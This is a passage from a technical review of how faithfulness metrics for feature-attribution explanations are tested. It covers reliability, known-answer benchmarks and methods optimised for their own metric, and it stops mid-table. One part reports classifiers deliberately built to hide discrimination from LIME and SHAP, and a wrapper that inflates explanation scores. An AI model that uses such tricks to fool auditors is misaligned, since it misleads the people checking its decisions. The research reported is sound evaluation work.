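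Gevaert and colleagues measured how much Sensitivity-n scores vary with the random draw of pixels. The metric removes random sets of n pixels and correlates each set's total attribution with the fall in the model's output. They used 100 sets per image, a tiny fraction of the possible sets, and repeated the measurement 100 times on 256 images. On large photographs, random draws caused much more of the variance in Sensitivity-n than in their own version of the metric, which removes whole segments of the image. An image has far fewer segments than pixels, so 100 random sets cover a larger share of the possible sets.

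A faithfulness score from a single run can be misleading. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activations into separate components. The test changes features inside the model and correlates the effects with the features' attributed importance. Each random seed draws its own 20 candidates for the test. Over ten seeds the correlation averaged 0.264, with a standard deviation of 0.184, but the single draw reported for the same settings gave −0.083. Swings of this size are unsurprising, because a correlation calculated from 20 items has a standard error of about 0.23 when there is no true relationship.

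Other researchers found very little variation between runs. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) reports that the insertion and deletion scores of most image attribution methods barely changed across three random seeds. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which measures how closely the attributions of one language model match those of another, repeated its test five times on 3,270 questions, and the agreement scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.007. An average over thousands of questions varies much less by chance than a correlation over 20 features.

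Rerunning a metric on a fixed model also misses the variation from retraining the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, in which the order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs. A metric may correctly give different results for such models, because they may use different features.

### Tiny changes and destructive ones

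Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built MetaQuantus, a general test of metrics. Like Tomsett and colleagues, they settle for reliability, which anyone can test by making controlled changes to the input and the model. A good metric's scores should barely change when the alteration is too small to affect the prediction, and should change a lot when the prediction does change.

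For the small change, they added noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel, or multiplied each of the network's weights by a random number very close to 1. They then checked how often each attribution method kept its rank on an image. They tested two faithfulness metrics, pixel flipping and Faithfulness Correlation (which works much like Sensitivity-n), on ImageNet with three attribution methods.

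| Metric | Rank unchanged after input noise | Rank unchanged after weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 34% | 33% |
| Pixel flipping | 71% | 72% |

Faithfulness Correlation's rankings of three methods on single images were no more repeatable than random rankings, in which each method would keep its rank a third of the time. Changes in the attribution maps could have contributed but are unlikely to be the main reason, because a metric that measures only how widely a map spreads its scores gave the same ranking every time.

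A metric's score should get worse after destructive noise is added to the input or the model's weights. The Faithfulness Correlation score got worse in 47% of cases with input noise and 55% with weight noise, which is about chance. For pixel flipping, the rates were 57% and 86%.

Hedström and colleagues combine these results into a score out of 1, on which Faithfulness Correlation got 0.48 and pixel flipping 0.70. They note that no metric was perfect, but this is partly because of how the score is calculated. One component is the average p-value of a statistical test comparing scores before and after a small change. If the two sets of scores differ only by random noise, p-values average about 0.5, so even a well-behaved metric will usually lose points on this component. Most of the metrics scored close to 0.5 on it.

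Like alpha, the MetaQuantus score measures reliability, so a high score doesn't show that a metric measures faithfulness. Checks against random maps have the same limit. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) recommends its metric for separating real attribution methods from random maps by a wider margin than other metrics do. A metric could do that and still rank the real methods incorrectly.

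### Averaging over many images

Researchers usually report a method's average score over hundreds or thousands of images, which should cancel out much of the noise on individual ones. Psychologists estimate this benefit with the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of an average over N images = Nα / (1 + (N − 1)α)

Here it gives the approximate correlation between the methods' average ranks on one set of N images and their average ranks on another set. The table applies it to three of the alphas that Tomsett and colleagues found:

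| Alpha | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Averaging over enough images keeps random variation between them from distorting the overall ranking, even when alpha is very low. Tomsett and colleagues averaged over 10,000 images, so their confidence intervals were narrow.

But those averages also showed the reversal between MoRF and LeRF and the change of winner between the two fills. These differences come from the tests themselves, so adding images only makes each of the conflicting rankings more certain. Averaging also can't correct a metric that consistently measures the wrong thing. *AttributionLab* (2023) found that insertion and deletion agreed only partly with known correct attributions when the altered images were unlike the training data.

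Comparing nearly tied methods takes many images. If one method beats another on 55% of images, a sample of 256 has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the result could easily be chance. With 10,000 images the standard error is half a point. Gevaert and colleagues recommend a statistical test on the paired scores, along with the share of images on which each method wins. They used this approach to compare DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, which takes less compute and compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of images under most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the two were much closer, and on MNIST DeepLIFT won on most images. An average over one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to results on another.

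To choose metrics, they run a pilot study on 64 images, discard metrics with an alpha below 0.3, and select from the rest those that have low correlations with one another. Discarding unreliable metrics did not settle which method was better. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the selected metrics but lost clearly on two deletion tests, one that removes whole segments of the image and one that counts how many pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes.

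Selecting for a high alpha is also risky because a metric can be consistent for a bad reason. LeRF consistently gave high ranks to an edge detector that ignores the network. Tomsett and colleagues advise developers to use several metrics, and Sarpong and Commey add that researchers should report where those metrics disagree. Readers still have to decide which metric measures the property relevant to them.

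Averages are less useful to someone who needs to evaluate one explanation, such as the rejected loan applicant. A method that scores better on 60% of inputs is the worse choice on the other 40%. A low alpha can mean that the metric is noisy or that different methods work better on different inputs, since Tomsett and colleagues' analogy counts both as disagreement between raters. Repeating the test on the same input can reveal noise from the metric's random draws, as Gevaert and colleagues did with Sensitivity-n. If the result is stable, the ranking for that input may be real, although a different fill could still reverse it.

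## Testing the metrics on models whose reasoning is known

A metric can rank attribution methods the same way on every image and still rank them wrongly. LeRF, for example, consistently gave good scores to an edge detector. To find such errors, researchers need a model for which they know the right explanation. Training a model on artificial data doesn't guarantee that they know it, because the model may learn a different rule from the one its designers intended.

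*AttributionLab* describes a network trained on two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other has a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. It still did so when only the edge objects were present, but with only the central objects its accuracy fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. An attribution that highlighted the central objects would match the designers' intentions but misdescribe the network.

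### A network with hand-set weights

The researchers behind *AttributionLab* therefore set every weight by hand. In their main test, each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background with the RGB value (20, 20, 20), and the network picks the colour with the most pixels. For each colour, a small detector examines one pixel at a time:

detector = ReLU(red match + green match + blue match − 2)

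Each match is 1 if the value is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The detector therefore outputs 1 only when all three values match. Later layers count the 1s for each colour, and a final step turns the counts into probabilities. In the correct attribution, pixels of the winning colour get 1, pixels of the other patch colours get −1, and background pixels get 0.

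Some extra channels imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. They activate at any pixel whose colour is neither a patch colour nor the background colour, and random weights connect them to the counting layers, so an unfamiliar colour changes the counts unpredictably.

An attribution method passes the test if its F1 score, which combines the share of its attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of the relevant pixels it covers, is at least 0.5. The results depended heavily on settings:

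- **Integrated gradients and occlusion** passed with the true background as their baseline and failed with black, (0, 0, 0), although the two colours look almost the same.
- **DeepSHAP** found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed only when the test ignored signs.
- **LIME** scores whole regions of an image, and it passed or failed depending on the algorithm that divided the image into regions.
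- **Grad-CAM** passed when the test considered only the pixels that count in favour of the winning colour.

The result for integrated gradients is less damaging than it looks, because background pixels have no effect only if a removed pixel takes the background colour. Turning one black disturbs the counts, and integrated gradients from a black baseline correctly includes that effect. The known answer therefore depends on a removal choice too. That choice is reasonable here because the designers know which colour the network treats as empty, but nobody knows this for an ordinary trained network.

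### Deletion and insertion next to the known answer

The same setup can test the metrics. The researchers ranked eight attribution methods by F1 score, then by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N with black as the fill. They calculated the rank correlation between each metric's ranking and the F1 ranking, and repeated the test in a version meant to avoid the disturbance from unfamiliar colours.

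The correlations they report don't match the ranks they print in the appendix, so the table gives both:

| | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disturbance, as reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| With the disturbance, from the printed ranks | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Without the disturbance, as reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Without the disturbance, from the printed ranks | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

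The metrics agree better with the known answer when unfamiliar colours don't disturb the model. The researchers conclude that strange inputs make these metrics unreliable, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Deletion ranks the eight methods in the same order in both versions, so its agreement improves only because the F1 ranking changes. According to the appendix, the two F1 rankings also use different known answers, one containing only the winning colour's pixels and the other containing the pixels of all four patches.

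With the disturbance, integrated gradients ranked first on insertion and deletion but seventh of eight on F1. According to the main text, it used a black baseline, the same colour as the metrics' fill, but an appendix lists the true background as the baseline. If the main text is right, integrated gradients ranked first on insertion and deletion because it removed pixels in the same way as those metrics.

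F1 also depends on the size of the scores, whereas deletion uses only their order. The researchers scale each map so that its highest score is 1. Suppose a map gives one relevant pixel a score of 1, the other 99 relevant pixels 0.1 and the background 0. Its scores on the relevant pixels add up to only about 11% of the maximum, so its F1 score is 0.20 and it fails. Yet it ranks every relevant pixel above every background pixel, as deletion requires. Some of the disagreement between the metrics and the known answer may come from this difference rather than from errors in the metrics.

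In a simpler setup, the network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. The metrics' correlations with the known answer were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N. However, the researchers had to change the metrics, because removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder the same. Their version removes one pixel at a time and counts a step as correct if the output changes. The output changes only when the pixel is white, and the known answer also treats exactly the white pixels as relevant, so the agreement was close to guaranteed.

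### Removal with the true distribution

Researchers who design the data can also avoid the need for an arbitrary fill. XAI-Bench, the synthetic benchmark that Liu and colleagues built for tables, generates features from a known distribution, such as a multivariate normal one, and computes labels from a formula. Researchers then train an ordinary model on the result. To remove a feature, they draw its value from its exact distribution given the remaining features. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the removed feature has

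mean = ρ × the other feature's value, and variance = 1 − ρ²

The paper's variance formula for the general case has a plus sign where there should be a minus. With a plus, the removed feature would become more uncertain the more the other features reveal about it.

The benchmark computes infidelity and four other metrics:

- **Faithfulness** is the single-feature correlation from the previous section, computed with the size of each change in output.
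- **Monotonicity** adds features in order of importance and checks whether their effects follow that order.
- **ROAR** applies a similar check to retrained models.
- **GT-Shapley** is the correlation with Shapley values computed from the exact conditional distributions.

The table shows the results for a neural network trained on data whose features have a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates conditional distributions instead of assuming that features are independent. MAPLE fits local models to similar data points, and breakDown picks features greedily by their effect on the output.

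| Metric | Random | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | breakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.002 | 0.651 | **0.799** | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.110 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.543 | **0.562** |
| ROAR (higher is better) | 0.380 | 0.455 | **0.465** | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.329 |
| GT-Shapley (higher is better) | 0.004 | 0.810 | **0.930** | 0.711 | 0.530 | −0.127 |
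| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | **0.019** | 0.126 |

BreakDown has the best monotonicity score and the worst GT-Shapley score. But monotonicity barely separates any method from random scores, and the paper's description of the metric contradicts its printed formula about which direction counts as correct. Other metrics also disagree, even when features are removed using the exact distribution. On a simulated version of a wine quality dataset, SHAPR has the best GT-Shapley score (0.945), but its ROAR score (0.549) is below that of random explanations (0.698).

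Liu and colleagues argue that on real data, researchers can only approximate the conditional distribution, and that the approximation may be very poor where data points are scarce. Their evidence is that SHAP scores lower than SHAPR on GT-Shapley, 0.810 against 0.930 in the table and 0.825 against 0.945 on the wine data. This gap shows that assuming independence moves an attribution away from the conditional Shapley values when features are correlated. They didn't test the approximation directly by running a metric with both exact and approximate removal.

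Conditional removal can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, as Covert and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose a model outputs x₂, both features equal 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The conditional Shapley values are 0.45 for x₁ and 0.55 for x₂. SHAP with the independence assumption gives 0 and 1, which matches what the model computes, but GT-Shapley uses the conditional values as ground truth. Liu and colleagues accept this distinction. For questions about the model, they recommend removal that treats features as independent, which their library includes as an option.

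The same effect complicates another of their findings, that explanations become less faithful as features become more correlated. On linear data with independent features, most methods had a faithfulness score above 0.9, while LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. But in a linear model with two features, removing x₁ changes the output by w₁(x₁ − ρx₂), which shrinks towards zero as the features become nearly identical. The attributions are then compared with tiny differences that reveal little about the weights, so part of the decline comes from the removal rule.

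### Models built to rely on one feature

Knowing a model's reasoning is most useful for testing whether a metric scores a right explanation above a wrong one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes such a test, called diagnosticity, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. Diagnosticity is the share of pairs of explanations in which a metric gives the more faithful one the better score.

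In 2025, Rawal, Fu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran this kind of test on three real datasets about lending and crime, using models that an earlier study had designed to deceive LIME and SHAP. Each model uses only a protected attribute, such as race or sex, to decide real cases, but switches to an irrelevant feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The explanation therefore hides the discrimination.

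Rawal and colleagues compared explanations that name the protected attribute with explanations that name a decoy. They scored both with PGI and with PGU, which perturbs the unimportant features instead and should give a small change. They also tested their own metric, AXE, which never runs the model on altered inputs:

1. Take the features that the explanation ranks highest for one case.
2. Find the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
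3. Predict the model's decision from its decisions on those similar cases.
4. Repeat for every case and report the share of correct predictions.

The table shows how often each metric scored the correct explanation above every decoy:

| Dataset | PGI | PGU | AXE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Communities and Crime | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
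| Total | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

PGI did worse than its total suggests, because the total counts only the decoys. In all four COMPAS tests, explanations that named some other irrelevant feature got a higher PGI score than those that named the protected attribute.

These failure rates come from models built to deceive perturbation methods, so they don't show how often PGI and PGU fail on ordinary models. The known answer also holds only for real cases. On altered inputs, the decoy does change the model's output, and PGI measures that change correctly. PGI is still the wrong test for an auditor looking for discrimination, because she cares about real applicants and defendants.

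PGI can also miss the right feature when nobody has tampered with the model. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive, applied to the point (2, 2). Small perturbations never reach the boundary at x₁ = 0, so PGI is zero whichever feature the explanation marks as important. Perturbations large enough to cross the boundary often produce points unlike the data. AXE gives the correct explanation a score of about 1.0 and the wrong one about 0.5.

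However, AXE measures how well features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. For the bank that records income in both dollars and euros but uses only the dollar column, both columns identify the same applicants as similar, so an explanation that names euros would get the same AXE score as one that names dollars. The experiment did not test this weakness because its decoys were poor predictors of the decisions, with AXE scores of 0.68 to 0.77.

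### From used features to scores

Knowing which features a model uses doesn't determine how much credit each one should get. Even on a linear model, weights and contributions can rank the features differently, and a benchmark has to use one of them as the correct answer. OpenXAI, which Park and colleagues used to test GOAR, uses the weights. Rawal and colleagues object that this gives every input the same correct explanation. They also point out that common agreement measures compare only ranks and signs. Under these measures, an explanation that ranks the first of two features higher gets the same score whether the weights are (0.99, 0.98) or (0.99, 0.01).

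*AttributionLab* tries to avoid the problem by making every relevant pixel equally important, but this isn't quite true of its main network. Suppose the winning colour has 100 pixels, the runner-up 99 and the other two 50 each. One more pixel of the runner-up lowers the winner's probability from 0.73 to 0.50, while one more pixel of a colour with 50 has almost no effect. If the explanation concerns the winning colour's count instead of its probability, pixels of the other colours have no effect at all. The known answer assigns −1 to every pixel of the other colours in either case, so it gets the direction of their effect right, but the size is only a convention.

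A similar convention weakens the conclusions of a test on decision trees by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. A decision tree checks one pixel after another until it reaches a prediction, so the pixels it used for an image are known exactly. The researchers trained trees on 50,000 images of simple shapes and scored the trees' own explanations on 2,000 others with four metrics:

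| Metric | Perfect score, according to the researchers | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate (single-feature correlation) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

They conclude that none of these metrics is reliable enough for real use. Three of them collapse on textured backgrounds, where blacked-out pixels look stranger, and this is good evidence that strange inputs affect the scores. The imperfect scores are weaker evidence. The path through the tree shows which pixels mattered, but the researchers chose to weight them by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at each step. This weighting may not match the change in output when a pixel turns black, which is what the metrics measure.

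There is also no reason for Region Perturbation to reach 1, because it is the average fall in the output and the labels in this dataset never exceed 0.92. A metric doesn't have to give the right explanation a perfect score, as long as it gives wrong ones a worse score. The experiment couldn't test whether the metrics do so, because it included no wrong explanations.

### Tied methods and trained networks

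A test with a known answer may not separate methods that all find the right features. In the test with white pixels, LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients all reached the best possible scores, 0.9754 on insertion and 0.0246 on deletion. The appendix of *AttributionLab* still ranks them differently. It even gives different ranks to integrated gradients with the default baseline and with the true baseline, although both baselines are black in this test. Such a test can show that Grad-CAM's blurry maps extend onto irrelevant pixels, but the order among the top methods is arbitrary.

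It is also uncertain whether results from designed models carry over to trained ones. The white-pixel network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard image classifier, but it works very differently from a trained network. The colour detectors in the main test treat (20, 20, 20) and (19, 20, 20) as completely different colours, while a trained network would probably respond to them in nearly the same way. The test may therefore exaggerate the harm from choosing black instead of dark grey. But Jain and colleagues found that black patches push a trained ResNet-50 towards unrelated classes, so the problem does occur in trained networks.

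The researchers compared their findings with attribution maps for a network trained on ImageNet and saw similar behaviour, but the correct attributions for those photographs aren't known. They claim only that if a method fails in their setup, it is unfaithful for at least some models, and that passing doesn't show it is faithful in general.

Liu and colleagues simulate data that resembles real data. For the wine dataset, they generated features from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the real features, and took the quality ratings from the most similar real wines. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different), individual features differed from the real ones by 0.20 on average and the ratings by 0.23, which they consider a good fit. But a normal distribution can't reproduce curved relationships between features, so the conditional distributions are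 exact only for the simulated wines.

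## Attribution methods optimised for the metric that judges them

On a linear model, a method that removes features the same way as the deletion test can get the best possible score. Some recent methods go further and use the score as their training objective. If the training works, such a method should rank first on that metric, so it is unclear how much ranking first shows.

### Training a network on the insertion score

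Møller and colleagues train a small network to produce attribution maps for a classifier whose weights stay fixed. Their method, Ra-NEM, starts from the formula for the insertion score. This score is the average output over every number k of restored pixels, so it equals the expected output for a single k drawn at random. A few random values of k are therefore enough, and the method doesn't have to compute the whole curve for an image of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels.

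Each training step works as follows:

1. The mask network reads the classifier's internal activations for a photograph and gives every pixel a score.
2. The program draws a random k, adds random noise to every score and keeps the k pixels with the highest totals.
3. It replaces the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the photograph or random noise, choosing among the three at random.
4. It runs the classifier on the result and records the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.
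5. It adjusts the mask network to raise that probability.

Step 2 is the Gumbel top-k trick. Because the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, keeping the k highest totals is equivalent to drawing k pixels one at a time without replacement, with probability proportional to e^score. If two pixels with scores of 2 and 1 are left, the first has a 73% chance of being drawn next. Training therefore samples both orders when two pixels are nearly tied.

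Step 5 needs a gradient, but the program either keeps or replaces each pixel, and a tiny change in a score usually doesn't change which pixels it keeps. Møller and colleagues therefore treat each pixel as partly kept, for the gradient calculation only, to a degree that rises smoothly as its score passes the k-th highest. The classifier still receives an image in which every pixel is either original or replaced.

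Optimising the area gives one ranking for all values of k, which may have to be a compromise. In the earlier example f(x) = 10x₁x₂ + 6x₃, with all features equal to 1 and a zero baseline, the best single feature is the third and the best pair is the first two, so no single ranking gives both. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the area finds the best set of every size only if no such conflicts occur, a condition they concede is unrealistic for many models.

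### Ra-NEM's scores against its rivals

The evaluation used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. The score is the insertion score with a blurred fill minus the deletion score with zeros, so higher is better. NEMt is an earlier mask network that looks for a small sufficient set of pixels without ranking them.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | NEMt | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
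| ResNet50 | **0.607** | 0.505 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | **0.468** | 0.440 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.304 | **0.532** | 0.313 |
| Vision transformer | **0.506** | 0.443 | 0.336 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth of nine on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that it can fail because it predicts a map in one pass, without testing anything on the image itself. The single pass also makes it about 3,000 times faster than RISE. Five repeated training runs for ResNet50 gave scores from 0.581 to 0.602, all above RISE's but slightly below the 0.607 in the main results.

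Both fills in this evaluation also occur in the training, and so does the third fill in a further test on ConvNeXt, which used the same fill for insertion and deletion:

| Fill in the test | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur for insertion, zeros for deletion | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| Zeros for both | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise for both | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
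| Blur for both | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Møller and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on the fill but the ranking appears stable. Ra-NEM stays first, although its lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. But the other two methods change places, with integrated gradients beating RISE under the standard pairing and losing to it whenever both tests use the same fill.

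Ra-NEM also passed a sanity check in which the researchers scrambled the classifier's weights and compared the maps before and after. The correlation was only 0.051, and they infer that Ra-NEM explains the classifier and has not just learned to outline objects. This inference is weak because the mask network reads the classifier's activations, so scrambling the weights would spoil its input even if it had only learned to outline objects.

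### Learn to Rank

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train on deletion and insertion together. Their method, AHA, replaces hard sorting with a soft version. It calculates how well each image region's score fits each rank, adds Gumbel noise, and rescales the table until every row and column sums to 1. It then adds up each region's values over the first k ranks to measure how far the region belongs to the top k, and fades the region by that amount.

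They rank square regions during training because a map optimised pixel by pixel could exploit fine patterns that the classifier is vulnerable to. For the same reason, they vary the size and position of the grid and penalise isolated peaks in the map.

AHA can also refine a map by taking a few more training steps on the image it is explaining. This refinement optimises nearly the same score that the evaluation then measures on that image. The table gives insertion minus deletion for a vision transformer on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. TIS removes random sets of patches and records the effect. MDA searches for the best patch order separately for each image, so it too optimises the metric.

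| Fill | AHA, refined | TIS | AHA | MDA | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.493 | 0.477 | 0.450 | 0.443 | 0.351 |
| Mean colour | 0.518 | 0.495 | 0.466 | 0.460 | 0.368 |
| Blur | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.504 | 0.464 | 0.387 |

All ten methods in the full comparison keep the same rank under all three fills. This fits Blücher and colleagues' finding that the difference between the two scores is steadier than either score alone. Optimising the metric didn't guarantee a better rank, since TIS, which doesn't optimise it, beat both MDA and the unrefined AHA.

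### Value Zeroing and the upper bound

A method can also match a metric without any training. In language models, Value Zeroing zeroes a token's internal representation and measures the effect. Huang and Chan (2026) observe in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that it should therefore, in theory, be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that track the output probability.

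Their own tests measured how often the predicted label flips, and the bound didn't hold in those tests. On deletion, Value Zeroing ranked first with the language model Llama and second with Mistral. On insertion, it ranked third with Llama and sixth with Mistral, out of nine methods.

The bound is doubtful even for probabilities, because a method that removes one word at a time misses words whose evidence overlaps. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) prove that occlusion is optimal for a metric that correlates each word's score with the effect of removing that word alone. But on comprehensiveness, which in their version removes words cumulatively, occlusion scored 0.509 on a sentiment classifier, behind LIME (0.682) and SHAP (0.612). Occlusion deletes words exactly as the test does, but this is not enough because it summarises the effects differently.

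### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan are mainly concerned with a different mismatch between methods and metrics. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed two metrics that zero words at random instead of removing them outright in a fixed order. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, zeroes the rest, and measures how close the model's next-word probabilities stay to the original ones. Soft-NC zeroes each word with that probability and measures how far the next-word probabilities move from the original ones. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

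A method that gives high scores to many words therefore keeps more of the text under Soft-NS and removes more of it under Soft-NC. Either way its score can rise for reasons unrelated to which words it picked. Huang and Chan found large differences on film reviews with Llama:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
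| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on Soft-NS, largely because they kept the most text. Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, is Huang and Chan's own method.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. Suppose one method scores four words (0.64, 0.16, 0.04, 0.04) and another scores them (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2). The first keeps 0.88 words on average and the second 1.6. With π = 0.4, the first method gets α = ½, the second gets α = 1, and the two lists become identical.

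The correction equalises the expected number of words but does not remove every difference of scale. Halving the second list to (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) leaves the relative importance of the words unchanged, but the correction turns it into about (0.61, 0.42, 0.29, 0.29), which is flatter than the list before halving.

Huang and Chan compute the corrected scores for 19 values of π and average the area under the curve over five datasets. Grad-ELLM came first on the corrected Soft-NC with both models, at 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral. No method dominated on the corrected Soft-NS. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words.

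Grad-ELLM's first-place rankings are less secure than they look. Soft-NC has no upper limit, and on Llama one question-answering dataset produced scores between 1.56 and 2.40, while every score on the other four was below 0.82. Without that dataset, Value Zeroing would come first with an average of 0.57 and Grad-ELLM fourth with 0.55. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM led the next method by 0.003. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model by picking the setting that did best on these same metrics, while most of the other methods ran at default settings. This tuning is a mild form of optimising for the metric, and it could easily account for the 0.003 lead on Mistral.

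The ranking also depends on how the test treats attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others. Huang and Chan's main test lets the model recalculate attention after zeroing words. A second version keeps the attention from the original text, so only the content of the zeroed words disappears. On Llama's corrected Soft-NC, Value Zeroing rose from eighth of nine in the main test to first in the second version, while Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh. Value Zeroing probably rose because it also removes a token's content without changing the attention.

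### Higher scores from the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that someone can raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the explanations. Sufficiency measures whether the highlighted words alone preserve the prediction. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

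They put a second network, a case detector, in front of a text classifier. It recognises whether an input is a complete text, only the words an explanation highlighted, or the text without those words. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions don't change. For highlighted words alone, the wrapper reports full confidence in the predicted label, and for the remainder it reports none. These are the comprehensiveness scores on film reviews:

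| Explanation | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random words scored higher than any real method did without it. The paper prints identical figures for random words on a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error. Hsia and colleagues also obtained optimal scores on EVAL-X with two simple schemes that encode the label in the explanation, although EVAL-X was designed to detect such encoding.

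Hsia and colleagues changed the classifier and kept the explanations, whereas Ra-NEM and AHA keep the classifier and change the explanations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Ra-NEM's maps are bad, but it does show that the score depends on how the classifier behaves on inputs that no user ever sends, and that this behaviour can change completely while everything a user sees stays the same.

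### A definition or a piece of evidence

Zhou and Shah argue that if a metric defines the quality of an explanation, one can search directly for the explanation that scores best. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already treated explanation as a search for the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah build a ranking from the most important word down, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film review sentences, this method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and also had the best sufficiency.

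They then looked for signs that the search had exploited the metric. The search also did well on average on several other metrics and was competitive in tests with known answers, and they found no strong evidence that it was exploiting the classifier. The other metrics were a weak check, though, because they all delete words in the same way as the metric that guided the search.

On a linear model their position is right, because the best deletion order ranks the features by the true effect of replacing each one with its baseline value. The optimised ranking is therefore preferable for anyone who wants to know that effect. Møller and colleagues similarly argue that if the insertion and deletion curves capture a desirable property, optimising them directly is a principled way to get good attributions.

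The objection is that a high score supports a method only if the method could have scored badly for being wrong. Integrated gradients was derived from principles that don't involve insertion curves, so a high insertion score is some evidence for it. A high score for Ra-NEM mainly shows that its training succeeded. Zhou and Shah also supply an argument for this side, because they point out that every attribution method ranks first on some metric, such as closeness to its own output.

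AHA's training restrictions are also a reason not to treat the score as the definition of a good explanation. If it were, a map that scored highly through fine patterns would be a good explanation, and there would be no reason to prevent it. Schinagl and colleagues restrict the search because they have some other idea of what a good map is, and they call deletion and insertion proxy measures.

Both positions can be right, because they concern different claims. An optimised map can be the best at identifying which pixels keep a classifier's output high when the rest are blacked out, but its score on that test is not evidence that it is more faithful than RISE in any wider sense.

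### Testing with a removal operation that training didn't use

One remedy is to train with some removal operations and test with others. Two of the papers include such tests, although neither describes them this way. Møller and colleagues trained a version of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with noise as the only fill and tested it with blur and zeros. It scored 0.465, almost the same as the version trained on all three fills (0.468) and above NEMt.

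Schinagl and colleagues ran ROAD, whose fill estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours, on 5,000 photographs that they had also used for deletion and insertion. Both columns give the gap between the two removal orders:

| Method | Black and blurred fills | ROAD's fill |
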